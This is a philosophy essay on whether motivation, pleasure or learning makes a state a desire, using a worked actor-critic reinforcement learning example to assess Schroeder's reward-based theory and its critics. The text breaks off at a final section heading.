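# Motivation, Pleasure and Learning in Actor-Critic Agents: Which Role Makes a State a Desire?

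## Three roles of desire and the parts of an actor-critic agent

A desire is the state of mind of someone who wants something, such as a cup of tea or news of an old friend. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state of mind a desire, and some now look for an answer in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can improve its behaviour by trial and error. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas traces the link to the mid-1990s, when neuroscientists found that an equation from reinforcement learning closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons. These neurons seem to contribute to action, pleasure and learning. An actor-critic agent, one of the older designs in the field, uses the same equation. Its separate components do much of what a person's desire seems to do as a single state, which makes it a good case for asking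 which effects a state must have to be a desire.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, or feel the urge to if she cannot do it straight away. She finds the thought of tea pleasant and her present lack of it unpleasant. A small addition to the example shows a further effect. If Nora turns into a side street on a whim in an unfamiliar town and finds a café that serves good tea, she is more likely to turn into that street the next time she wants tea there.

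These effects belong to three roles. The motivational role of a desire is to produce action toward its object, as when it gets Nora to the kettle. The hedonic role is to produce pleasure when the desire seems satisfied and displeasure when it seems frustrated. The learning role is to make the object strengthen the behaviour or connections that led to that object, as the tea strengthened the turn into the side street.

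Nora's actions depend on her beliefs. She fills the kettle because she believes this is a way to get tea. Her pleasure depends on how things seem to her, so a tin with the right label pleases her until she opens it and finds buttons. The learning happens after the tea and becomes apparent on later occasions, and Nora need not notice it.

Usually the three come as a package, but small mishaps pull them apart. With a heavy cold, Nora may go to the trouble of making tea and get no pleasure from it. On a train with no buffet car she may long for tea while there is nothing for her to do about it. Nobody in the debate denies that a desire for tea normally plays all three roles. The dispute is over which of them Nora could lose and still want tea, and four answers to it are these:

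- On the action-based theory, to desire something is to have a disposition to act so as to bring it about.
- On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to have a disposition to take pleasure in it, or in imagining it.
- On the reward-based theory, to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, which means roughly that one's representations of it drive a certain kind of learning.
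- On the holistic theory, a desire is whatever shows enough of the typical features of desire, none of them essential.

The action-based theory has the most adherents. Many of them prefer a version with beliefs in it, on which someone who desires tea has a disposition to do whatever she believes likely to get her tea. Without that addition, a stutterer's tendency to stutter would count as a desire to stutter. The reward-based theory is the work of the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who set it out in 2004 and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. It is probably the least intuitive of the four, since nobody picks up the idea of wanting by hearing about reward-based learning, and much of the case for it comes from neuroscience. (There are also theories that tie desire to judgments of goodness or to attention. The basic actor-critic algorithm has no obvious counterpart to either.)

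The distinction between intrinsic and instrumental desires applies across all of these theories. Nora wants the tea for itself, so her desire for it is intrinsic. She wants the kettle to boil only as a means to the tea, so that desire is instrumental. A desire can also be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. Haas points out that Schroeder's definition is limited to intrinsic desires.

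The other distinction is between standing and occurrent desires. A person has a standing desire even while asleep, whereas an occurrent desire is having effects now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months before he gets them. For most of that time the desire has no effects, but now and then it produces a thought, a feeling or a trip to a shop. An occurrent desire doesn't have to determine what a person does. Someone who is up and making breakfast may still have an occurrent desire to be in bed, because it keeps making her think about it.

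### The algorithm

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe an agent and an environment that interact in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a number r, the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run.

In the algorithm, "reward" means the number that the agent receives after a step, whereas in Schroeder's reward-based theory of desire, a reward is whatever a system treats as a source of positive learning signals. If a drink of juice comes with the number 1, the number is the reward in the algorithm's sense, and the drink is a candidate for being a reward in Schroeder's. For an artificial agent, a designer decides which events produce the number. The source is harder to identify for animals, because nothing outside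 an animal supplies the number. For this reason, the "environment" of a biological agent includes parts of its own body and brain.

Rewards that lie further off count for less. A discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less, so that the total from a given moment is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the very next step counts as 1, and the same reward one step later counts as 0.9.

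The agent has two components that learn. The policy, or actor, maps a situation to probabilities of actions; π(a|s) stands for the probability of action a in state s. A common way to build it is to store a number h for each action in each state, which Sutton and Barto call a preference, and to turn these numbers into probabilities with the softmax rule:

π(a|s) = exp(h(s,a)) / Σ exp(h(s,b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b available in s, so the probabilities add up to 1. Actions with equal preferences are equally probable, and an action becomes more probable as its preference rises relative to the others.

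The value function V(s), or critic, predicts the total future reward from a situation s, assuming the agent keeps following its current policy. "Actor" and "critic" are only names for components. Each can be a table of numbers in a small problem and is typically a neural network in a large one.

Value and reward can differ widely in the same state. In Haas's example, drinking coffee may be rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high expected value because it is a necessary step toward drinking the coffee.

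One step of the algorithm then goes as follows.

1. The agent draws an action a from the probabilities π(a|s).
2. The environment returns the reward r and the next state s′.
3. The critic computes the prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). If s′ is the end of the trial, V(s′) is 0.
4. The critic corrects its prediction: V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.
5. The actor adjusts its parameters θ, which in the simplest case are just the preferences: θ ← θ + βδ∇log π(a|s).
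6. The state s′ takes the place of s, and the cycle starts again.

The step sizes α and β set how far a single experience moves the critic and the actor.

The prediction error in step 3 compares two estimates of the total reward to come. Before the action, the critic's estimate was V(s). After the action, the critic has a better-informed estimate, which is the reward that arrived plus the discounted prediction from the new state. If this second estimate is higher, things have gone better than predicted and δ is positive. This is called temporal-difference learning because it uses the difference between predictions made at successive times. Haas illustrates it with a forecaster who on Monday gives Saturday a 90 per cent chance of rain and on Tuesday gives it 60 per cent. The forecaster can lower Monday's figure without waiting for Saturday.

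In step 5, the expression ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the action just taken more probable. A positive δ moves them that way and a negative δ moves them the opposite way. The logarithm has a practical purpose. It divides the change by the action's present probability, which offsets an unfair advantage: an action that the agent already takes often gets more updates than a rare one, and could pull ahead by sheer frequency. For the softmax rule the expression takes a simple form. The preference for the action taken changes by βδ(1 − π(a|s)), and the preference for every other action b changes by −βδπ(b|s). (The textbook's full version also multiplies the actor's change by γ once for every step since the start of the trial. On the first step that factor is 1.)

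### Two presses of a button

A small example illustrates all of this. A light comes on, and the agent can press a left or a right button. If it presses left, juice comes into view, and on the next step it gets a drink worth a reward of 1. If it presses right, nothing happens and the trial ends. Once the juice is in view, the agent has no further choice to make. All values and preferences start at 0, so left and right each have a probability of 0.50. The discount is 0.9, the critic's step size is 0.5 and the actor's is 1. Suppose the agent happens to press left on its first two trials.

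| Trial and step | Reward | Old prediction V(s) | Discounted new prediction γV(s′) | δ | Critic afterwards | Probability of left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, press left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no change | 0.50 |
| 1, drink | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | V(juice) = 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2, press left | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | V(light) = 0.225 | 0.61 |
| 2, drink | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | V(juice) = 0.75 | 0.61 |

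On the first trial, the agent learns nothing from the press. The critic predicted no reward at the light and predicts none at the sight of the juice, so δ is 0. When the drink arrives, δ is 1, and the critic raises its prediction for the juice halfway, to 0.5. The actor still does not change, because only one action was available there and its probability was already 1.

On the second trial the press again brings no reward, but it now leads to a state with a prediction of 0.5. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The critic raises V(light) by half of that, to 0.225. The actor adds 0.45 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.225 to the preference for left and subtracts the same amount from the preference for right. The two preferences now differ by 0.45, so the softmax rule gives left a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.45)), or about 0.61. This unrewarded step has made the agent more likely to press left.

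The critic's prediction for the juice therefore took the place of a reward at the press. If the critic's predictions had stayed at 0, δ at the press would have been 0 on every trial, and the agent would have gone on choosing between the buttons at random however many drinks it had. This depends on the one-step version of the algorithm. Sutton and Barto also give a version with eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent actions. With a trace, the drink on the first trial would already have strengthened the press before it.

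The agent can also learn from pressing the other button. If it presses right on the third trial, the reward is 0 and the trial ends, but the critic had predicted 0.225 at the light, so δ is −0.225. This lowers the preference for right and raises the preference for left, so the probability of pressing left rises to about 0.67.

Over many trials, V(juice) approaches 1, V(light) approaches 0.9, and the agent comes to press left almost every time. By then δ is close to 0 at both steps. The drink still brings a reward of 1, but the critic now fully predicts it. So the agent presses the button most reliably when its learning signal is nearly zero.

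### What the choice depends on

The agent picks a button using only its policy. The formula for π(a|s) contains only the preferences, not V(light) or V(juice). Sutton and Barto state that such an agent can select actions "without consulting a value function", although it may use one to learn the policy.

The critic can change what the agent does, even drastically, but only through what the actor learns. Suppose that after the second trial someone resets both preferences to 0 and leaves the critic alone. The probability of left drops back to 0.50, even though the critic still predicts 0.75 at the sight of the juice. Suppose instead that someone leaves the preferences alone and sets both of the critic's values to 100. On the next trial the probability of left is still 0.61. But if the agent does press left, δ is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10, and the actor's update pushes the probability of left below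 one in a thousand.

The critic in this example could not choose a button, because it stores one number for the light and no separate numbers for left and right. To rank the buttons, it would need a prediction for each action or a model of where each button leads. Some other algorithms have one or the other and use their predictions to choose. Most of Sutton and Barto's book is about such methods, which explains why they make the general remark in its opening chapter that agents choose based on value judgments. The remark is not true of the standard actor-critic agent.

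Philosophical discussions can blur this point. Tan's Brown University thesis, *Can machines have desires?*, applies the reward-based theory to an actor-critic agent that balances a pole on a cart. In Tan's simplified account, the critic estimates a reward for each of the two available movements, and the actor uses these estimates in choosing between them. The prediction error is also simplified to the reward received minus the reward expected, with no term for the next state. Such an agent would be more unified than the standard one, since the same estimates would both guide its choices and supply its learning signal. But it would have trouble with the light and juice example. The press itself never brings a reward, so the error at the press would be 0 on both trials, and the agent's tendency to press left rather than right would not grow.

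### A first assignment of roles

The motivational role seems to belong to the policy, which moves the agent. But a desire moves a person toward its object, and nothing in this policy represents the juice. The policy contains a number attached to pressing left when the light is on. An observer who knows the set-up can see that the number is there because of the juice, but the agent has no belief that the button will bring juice. This may not matter on the simple action-based theory, but on the version that includes beliefs, the policy has at best part of what a desire requires.

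Reward determines what counts as success. If the designer had attached the reward of 1 to the right button, the same two components with the same equations would have ended up pressing right. But reward does not determine what the agent does now. Before the first trial, a drink would have produced a prediction error of 1, the largest in the example, yet the agent was no more likely to press left than right. A commenter on the post *Human preferences as RL critic values* similarly argued that heroin would greatly excite their reward system, but that it would be wrong to conclude that they prefer heroin. Even if a system would learn strongly from something, it may not be acting or planning to get it.

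The critic turns the reward into a teaching signal for the policy. In the network version that Sutton and Barto describe, the actor does not receive the reward directly, only δ. They therefore distinguish the reward signal from the reinforcement signal, which directs the changes a learning algorithm makes. In the actor-critic agent, the reinforcement signal is δ, and reward is only one of its three terms.

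The actor and the critic both learn from the same δ at the same step. At the press on the second trial, a δ of 0.45 raised both the critic's prediction for the light and the actor's preference for left. The critic's correction would have been the same whichever button had produced that δ, because the critic's rule takes no account of the action. The actor's rule does, so its correction favoured the button that the agent pressed. Sutton and Barto compare the critic's learning to classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another regardless of what it does, and the actor's learning to instrumental conditioning, in which an animal comes to repeat what paid off. The actor's rule makes actions more probable when a positive δ follows them, while the critic's rule shrinks δ toward 0, so the actor has less to learn from as the critic's predictions improve.

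A desire plays the learning role by making its object strengthen the behaviour that led to it. In the example, the object is the drink, and the number that comes with it is the ultimate source of the strengthening. The critic computes the signal, and the tendency that gets stronger, pressing left, is in the actor. So even the learning role alone does not belong to a single part of the agent, and anyone who wants to identify a desire with "the part that learns" has to say which part of the process they mean.

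Ben wants his skates even while he is asleep, so a standing desire, unlike an occurrent one, must be something that lasts. The agent's preferences and values stay in memory between trials, even if the agent is switched off, but a reward or a prediction error exists only at the step that produces it. If δ has anything to do with desire, the standing desire must therefore be a lasting feature of the agent, such as its tendency to produce a positive δ when the drink arrives, rather than δ itself. Even that tendency needs careful description, because it shrinks as the critic's predictions improve, and a person does not normally stop wanting tea by becoming good at predicting it.

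The hedonic role is the hardest to place because no term in the equations is labelled "pleasure". Sutton and Barto suggest that in a biological system one might think of rewards as analogous to experiences of pleasure and pain. However, they offer this only as an explanatory analogy, and they also describe values in terms of pleasure, as a more farsighted judgment of how pleased one is with one's situation. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, tentatively matched reward to liking, δ to learning, and the agent's inclinations to act to wanting. His match for wanting agrees with the assignment of motivation to the policy, but reward is only one of several options for liking. When the agent pressed left for the second time, the reward was 0 and δ was 0.45, so something pleasant happened at that step if δ is the nearest thing the agent has to pleasure,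 but not if reward is. Someone who thinks that pleasure has to be felt may well deny that either number is a serious candidate.

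## The case for learning as the essential role

Schroeder's reward-based theory developed from an idea of Fred Dretske's. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske asked how a person's reasons can explain what she does when nerves and muscles already seem to explain her every movement. Part of his answer was that her desires determine which outcomes reinforce her behaviour. He did not build a complete theory of desire on this idea, according to Schroeder's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

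### Triggers and wiring

Dretske's answer depends on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates it with a thermostat that turns on a heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the heater comes on now. The structuring cause is what someone did to connect the thermostat to the heater, which explains why the heater comes on rather than the washing machine. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defined structuring causes as events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect. In his example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

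On Dretske's view, reasons and nerve signals do not compete, because they are different kinds of causes. Nerve signals trigger a movement, while reasons help explain how the nervous system came to produce that movement in response to those signals. Suppose an animal is in an inner state C, which indicates some condition, such as a light being on. The animal makes a movement M, and a stimulus R follows. If the arrival of R tends to build a link from C to M, Dretske identifies this tendency with a "pure desire" for R.

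The agent with two buttons fits this description quite well. The light triggers the press. The agent favors the left button because an earlier drink of juice raised the critic's prediction for juice, which in turn strengthened the preference for left. On Dretske's account, the agent's desire for juice is its tendency to change in this way when juice arrives.

Many critics thought that Dretske had missed the target. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), they wanted to know how the content of a mental state helps to cause each particular movement, whereas Dretske had explained why states of one type cause movements of one type. Ludwig presses a similar point with someone who has existed for exactly five minutes. If this person opens a window, it seems fine to explain it by saying that he wanted some fresh air, although he has no learning history to speak of.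 Ludwig also points out that the same belief can lead to very different behaviour. A man who thinks you have insulted him may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants, and a link from one inner state to one movement cannot explain all of that. (Ludwig's main target is Dretske's account of belief, but he thinks that similar criticisms apply to desire.)

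The agent gives the example of the five-minute-old man some support. If someone typed the preferences 0.225 and −0.225 into a new agent, it would press left with a probability of 0.61 on its first trial, just like the agent that had already received juice twice. Dretske would have to say that the new agent desires juice, since juice would reinforce its behaviour, but that this desire has nothing to do with its pressing left. That is acceptable for so simple a machine, but much harder to accept for a man who opens a window and says he wanted some air.

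In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) list Dretske among the philosophers who take desire to be essentially a motivational state. Their classification is understandable because the links he describes all end in movements. But a pure desire has its effect before the movement it helps explain, and Schroeder's theory develops this feature much further.

### The common-cause argument

Schroeder set out his argument in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), developed it. In outline it goes like this:

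1. Desire is a natural kind. The word refers to whatever in fact causes the actions, feelings and thoughts that people associate with wanting things, even if this turns out to be something unfamiliar.
2. In human beings and many other animals, a single structure, the dopamine-releasing reward system, is the common cause of those effects.
3. What this structure does is produce a learning signal.
4. So to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, which means having a capacity to represent it that contributes to the learning signal. Action and pleasure are normal effects of desire and no part of its essence.

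The model for the natural-kind premise is water. People identified water as the clear, wet, drinkable liquid long before they knew chemistry. Chemists then found that it is H₂O, which explains those properties. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes the same but has a different composition, XYZ. Many people agree with him that this liquid is not water. If "desire" works the same way, motivation and pleasure are like wetness and clarity. People use them to recognize desires, but science has to discover what a desire is.

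Arpaly and Schroeder do not need a demanding notion of a natural kind for this. As Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, reports, they mean only a kind that scientists find useful for explaining, predicting and controlling psychological phenomena. (Pober accepts the natural-kind approach but would identify desires with the system's predictions of reward.)

The common-cause premise is a claim about anatomy. The reward system consists mainly of two small midbrain areas, the ventral tegmental area and the pars compacta of the substantia nigra. Their neurons release dopamine in many other parts of the brain, including the dorsal striatum, which helps select actions. Tan, whose thesis follows Schroeder closely, describes how the dorsal striatum combines information from the senses and from regions involved in thought with dopamine from the reward system, then influences the areas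 that control movement. This closely resembles the everyday picture in which perception, belief and desire together produce an action. Dopamine also reaches areas that seem to be involved in pleasure, and many drugs that cause pleasure act at least partly through the reward system.

These facts could also support a pleasure theory of desire. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo, who also took the reward system to be the source of action, concluded in 1990 that its activity is pleasure, so desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder replies that pleasure lies further downstream. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry cites evidence that rats still enjoy tastes after losing their reward systems and that some drugs cause pleasure without involving the system. Schroeder argues that if the system's activity is neither pleasure nor movement, it is best described as a signal that strengthens or weakens whatever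 the animal has just been doing, perceiving or thinking.

Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His partner approaches, he takes a matching step back, and she smiles. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, the step becomes more likely next time, and the smile (or something it signifies, such as her approval) is a reward for him. On the theory, he desires it, even when he is asleep, because a standing desire is a lasting feature of how his reward system is organised. Pober compares this to a light bulb with a switch. Representing the smile flips the switch, the learning signal is the light, and the desire is the bulb, which is there whether or not it is on.

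The theory also helps explain the strength of desires. A father who wants his daughter to do well may do less for her when he is sleepy or in a low mood. He may be far more upset at the thought of a dog biting her than at the thought of chicken pox, even if he considers the two equally bad for her. It would be odd to conclude that the strength of his desire changes accordingly. On the reward-based theory, it can stay the same while its effects on action and feeling vary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, holistic theories share this advantage. But the learning signal varies too. In the agent, δ at the drink shrinks toward 0 as the critic learns to predict the reward, even though the reward is 1 every time. So the strength of a desire would have to be what its object contributes to the signal, not the signal's size on a given occasion.

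The ordinary meaning of "reward" supports the same conclusion more directly. Tan imagines Yuko, who buys tickets for a hike on the Inca trail to reward her girlfriend for getting into graduate school. If the girlfriend secretly dreads long days in the heat, Yuko has not managed to reward her. It seems that something can be a reward for someone only if that person desires it, so a theory of reward should also be a theory of desire.

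The review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the meaning of "reward" changes during Schroeder's argument. In everyday speech, a reward is something a person deserves or has worked for, and people expect it to change behaviour because the recipient hopes for more. In psychology, a reward is whatever reinforces behaviour, whether or not anyone notices. Learning theory can explain rewards in the psychologist's sense, but Yuko's tickets are meant as a reward in the everyday sense. This objection seems right, but the argument from the common cause does not depend on the everyday meaning, so it has to be judged on its evidence.

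### What the evidence supports

In one experiment that Tan cites, Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001) played rats a tone of a particular frequency and then stimulated the ventral tegmental area. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised to process that frequency better. When the experimenters blocked dopamine receptors in the auditory cortex, it did not reorganise.

This experiment is good evidence that dopamine can act as a teaching signal, and that it can teach more than habits of movement. Perhaps something similar happens when people learn Braille and begin to feel differences between patterns of dots that other people can't tell apart. But the experiment is weaker evidence about desire. The electrode replaced whatever would normally have triggered the dopamine, and there is no reason to think the rats wanted to hear the tone.

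The evidence that dopamine matters for action comes largely from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons and, in extreme cases, leaves the patient completely paralysed. Tan adds that these patients do not regain voluntary movement by thinking about what it would be best or right to do, which suggests that such beliefs cannot replace what the reward system normally contributes. The review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that rodents genetically engineered to have no working dopamine system will starve unless someone feeds them artificially or stimulates them with caffeine.

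But the same reviewer suggests that every desire may have to act through the dopamine system while only some desires reside in it. Others might come from elsewhere, such as a person's judgments about what would be best, and use the dopamine system to get the body moving. Damage to the system could then stop every desire from producing movement, even if some desires reside elsewhere. The reviewer thinks that some such division would help to explain self-control, where one desire seems able to recruit a separate system in the prefrontal cortex against another. In a review of *Three Faces of Desire*, Behme raises a related doubt about Schroeder's use of Tourette's syndrome. Behme finds it unclear why a theory of desire should explain normal and dysfunctional behaviour in the same way.

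Parkinson's disease is also problematic as evidence for a theory on which learning is essential. Levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, can restore a patient's movement in about an hour. That is much too fast for him to have relearned how to walk, so his difficulty is not a failure of learning. The paralysis supports the claim that the reward system is a cause of action, but it suggests that the system contributes in some way other than by teaching.

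Other evidence also makes it harder to claim that the reward system's function is to produce a learning signal. The standard view is the reward prediction error hypothesis, on which brief changes in the firing of dopamine neurons carry something like the δ of temporal-difference learning. Sutton and Barto, quoted in *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas 2023), describe delivering this error signal as "one of the functions" of that activity. Schroeder's argument needs a stronger claim, because if the system has several functions, its being the common cause of action and pleasure is no reason to single out learning as its essence. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* mentions that dopamine also signals novelty and uncertainty, and that 14 per cent of dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant stimuli such as pain. The reviewer also doubts that the brain has the one-way order Schroeder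 describes, with reward upstream of both pleasure and action. The circuits may run in loops, in which case "common cause" would be too simple a description.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has long defended a different account of dopamine, including in a 2012 paper. He thinks its main function is to give things incentive salience, which makes them attractive to the animal and draws it toward them. On this account, the common cause exists, but it looks much more like motivation than learning.

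Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed another alternative, based on recordings in mice. They argued that dopamine helps an animal work backwards from a reward to its likely cause, rather than signalling an error in a forward prediction. Pober cites both Berridge and Jeong and colleagues as doubting that these brain areas compute reward, but considers the prediction error model itself safe. That seems too optimistic, since Jeong and colleagues were attacking that model.

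Qian and colleagues (2025) argued, from further experiments on mice, that prediction errors explain the dopamine signals after all, given the right assumptions about how the mice represent their situation. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) reported that dopamine in one part of the mouse striatum signals how unexpected the animal's own movement was, regardless of reward. This signal seems to strengthen movements just because the animal repeats them. If so, some dopamine signals produce learning without constituting anything as a reward. It is still reasonable to say that dopamine's role is learning, but less clear that this is a single kind of learning, driven by reward.

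Schroeder's theory also faces a difficulty about the objects of desire. On his account of the brain, some intrinsic desires sit in parts of the hypothalamus that monitor things like blood sugar and salt. The desire for food is then instrumental, a means to keeping these levels where they should be. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* objects that this is hardly what a hungry child wants for its own sake when she reaches for a roll. The theory can thus depart far from ordinary opinion about what people want, as well as about what wanting is.

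### Creatures that only learn

The best-known objection to the theory is that it allows desires in a creature that can neither move nor feel. Imagine a creature that can represent the weather and that undergoes reward-based learning whenever it represents a sunny day. Sunshine doesn't please it, clouds don't bother it, and it would do nothing to bring about better weather even if it could. On the reward-based theory, it desires sunny days. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry admits that this can be hard to swallow and cites versions of the criticism by Michael Bratman, Andrew Brook and Noa Latham. Bratman's dates from 1990 and had Dretske as its target, so the worry is older than Schroeder's theory. (The creature is also stranger than Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, which cannot act but do have feelings about the weather.)

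The reply relies on the natural-kind premise. Before chemistry, people would have found it outlandish that something could be water without being wet or drinkable, but the ice on a distant comet is water. If "desire" is also a natural-kind term, then our sense that a desire must move or please somebody reflects only how desires usually appear. Someone who accepts this has no reason to trust her intuitions about the creature.

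In *Is "desire" a natural kind term?* (2005), the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, blogging as Neil the Ethical Werewolf, argues that "desire" is not one. He grants Schroeder all the neuroscience and describes two imaginary species. The Unconditionable are born fully formed and cannot learn from rewards. When they believe that doing A will bring about B, and they have a certain attitude to B, they do A. They are happy if they succeed and disappointed if they fail. The Creatures of Habit have reward systems like ours, but their only behavior is tics. If a tic happens to come before something they represent as a reward, that kind of tic becomes more frequent. They never do anything because they believe it will get them what they represent as a reward.

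Sinhababu thinks that the Unconditionable have desires and the Creatures of Habit do not, and that the reward-based theory gets both cases wrong. He concludes that desire "wears its essence on its sleeve", meaning that its power to cause action and pleasure is essential to it.

A defender of Schroeder can treat the Unconditionable as a psychological Twin Earth. They have a state that does what desire does, as XYZ does what water does, and their word for wanting refers to that state, but it isn't desire. This position is consistent. But while declining to call XYZ water wrongs nobody, it seems much worse to tell people who plan, hope and grieve as we do that they have never wanted anything, just because they were born knowing what we have to learn. One comment on Sinhababu's post compares this to the charge of chauvinism in the philosophy of mind. If humans always committed the gambler's fallacy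 and another species, otherwise just like us, did not, it would be absurd to deny on that ground that its members have beliefs.

The same commenter thinks Sinhababu's conclusion goes too far, because desire could be a natural kind, in the sense that there are scientific laws about it, and still have an essence that is obvious to everyone. This seems correct, so Schroeder has to show that desire's essence is hidden as well as that desire is a natural kind. The intuitions about the Unconditionable are evidence that its essence isn't hidden. How much that evidence counts depends on whether people are as willing to defer to neuroscience about desire as to chemistry about water, which is far from clear.

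The actor-critic agent is very nearly a Creature of Habit. It tends to press left because of what followed its earlier presses, and it has no belief that the button will bring juice. A small change to the agent raises the opposite question. Engineers often stop a network from learning before they put it to use. In the two-button agent, this would mean setting both step sizes, α and β, to 0. After the second trial, it would go on pressing left with a probability of 0.61 for as long as anyone left it running, and no drink would ever strengthen anything in it again. On the reward-based theory, an agent that had a desire for juice would lose it at that moment, although its behaviour on the next trial would be no different. (The frozen agent is not one of the Unconditionable either, since it has neither beliefs nor feelings.)

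### Does the argument carry over to the agent?

Tan, in an undergraduate thesis from 2019, argues that actor-critic agents can have desires. The reward-based theory requires an agent to represent something as a reward, so Tan first needs an account of what gives a state inside a machine its content. The thesis takes one from Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Roughly, Shea's idea is that inner states have content when they help a system to perform a task in the right way. Tan applies his conditions to an agent that learns to balance a pole on a cart:

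- The system must produce the outcome robustly. The trained agent brings the pole back up whichever way it tips. A cart that always moved right could do this only with a hinge that never let the pole tip left.
- Some process must have stabilised the outcome. This excludes a ball that bounces around in a box until it happens to leave through a hole. Learning from feedback counts as such a process, so the system does not need an evolutionary history.
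- The system must exploit correlations between its inner states and the relevant conditions. In the agent, δ corresponds exactly to the difference between actual and expected reward, and the agent uses it to correct its expectations.

The remaining step is to show that the agent represents something as a reward. Tan points to the order of subtraction in the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. A positive error makes the agent favour the action it has just taken. If the order were reversed, the agent would come to favour actions that brought less reward than it expected. Because the reward received is added rather than subtracted, it pushes the agent toward whatever produced it. On Schroeder's theory this is what it takes to be a reward, and Tan concludes that the agent plausibly has desires.

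The agent in the thesis differs from the standard one in two relevant ways. One is that its critic directly influences the choice of action. Tan partly relies on this influence to explain how the critic's estimates get their content. Without it, the estimates are still used to compute δ and can be more or less accurate, so Shea's account could probably give them content on that basis.

The other, more serious difference is where the reward comes from. In Tan's agent, the critic computes the reward from a description of the new state, such as the angle of the pole. A representation of the pole therefore contributes to the learning signal, as Schroeder's definition requires. In the standard algorithm, the environment sends the reward as a number. When the agent with two buttons gets its drink, it also receives a 1, and it would receive the same 1 if it couldn't tell juice from water. The agent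 represents the juice only as a state for which the critic has a prediction. So it learns from reward, but it is doubtful that it uses a representation of juice to constitute juice as a reward.

One way to repair the argument is to count whatever detects the juice and issues the number as part of the agent, as the corresponding machinery in an animal's brain presumably is part of the animal. Schroeder's definition would then fit. The desire for juice would lie in that detector and its connection to the learning signal, not in the actor or the critic.

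Even with this repair, the agent lacks the causal structure that led Schroeder to his theory. He claims that in human beings the neural basis of reward is the normal cause of pleasure and "an important cause of motivation". Something similar is true of the agent over training, because the same δ shapes both the critic and the actor, but it is not true at the moment the agent acts. On the third trial, the light comes on and the agent picks a button at random, with probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39. No reward has yet arrived on that trial, and the δ for the press cannot exist until the press is over. If a fault held δ at 0 from then on, the agent would stop learning but keep pressing, whereas a person who loses the dopamine system freezes.

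In Dretske's terms, the light is the triggering cause of the press, and past rewards and prediction errors are among the press's structuring causes. Similarly, a piano teacher can be the common cause of a pupil's fingering and her taste in music, but the teacher does not move the pupil's fingers when she plays alone at home. If a desire must be active in producing the action it explains, neither reward nor δ is a good candidate for a desire in this agent.

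Schroeder's defenders have a good reply to the objection that the agent lacks the common cause. They use the common cause to find out what desire is in human beings, where the word got its meaning. Once they know its essence, they need to look only for that essence in other cases. Chemists did not have to check that the ice on a comet was drinkable before they called it water. Similarly, the defenders can say that a machine that constitutes things as rewards would have desires, whatever causes its movements.

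But the reply depends on having described the essence of desire correctly in humans, and the human evidence allows more than one description. Dopamine seems both to drive learning and to keep a person moving toward what she wants. One could describe the reward system as a source of learning signals, as Schroeder does, or as a source of both learning signals and motivation. The choice makes little practical difference in humans, because the same neurons do both jobs, but it is decisive for the agent, because δ only drives learning and so fits only the first description. The common-cause argument cannot settle which description gives the essence of desire, since both describe the same cause.

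## Received reward or expected reward: which signal is the desire

If Schroeder is right that desires are states of a learning system, a desire could still belong with either of two inputs to the prediction error, the reward that has just arrived or the predictions of reward to come. Arpaly and Schroeder place it with received reward. On their theory, Juan's desire for his partner's approval is the lasting feature of his brain that makes her smile count as a reward when he sees it. Pober keeps most of their theory but places the desire with expected reward.

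Pober describes the reward system as continuously computing two streams of information. The received-reward stream registers how much reward the animal is getting now, and the expected-reward stream registers how much it can expect next. On Pober's revised reward theory, to desire something is to expect, through the expected-reward stream, that it will be rewarding. A standing desire is a readiness to respond to cues. For example, a monkey desires juice if signs of juice set off learning signals in its reward system because they are signs of juice.

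### Frog legs and a Milky Way

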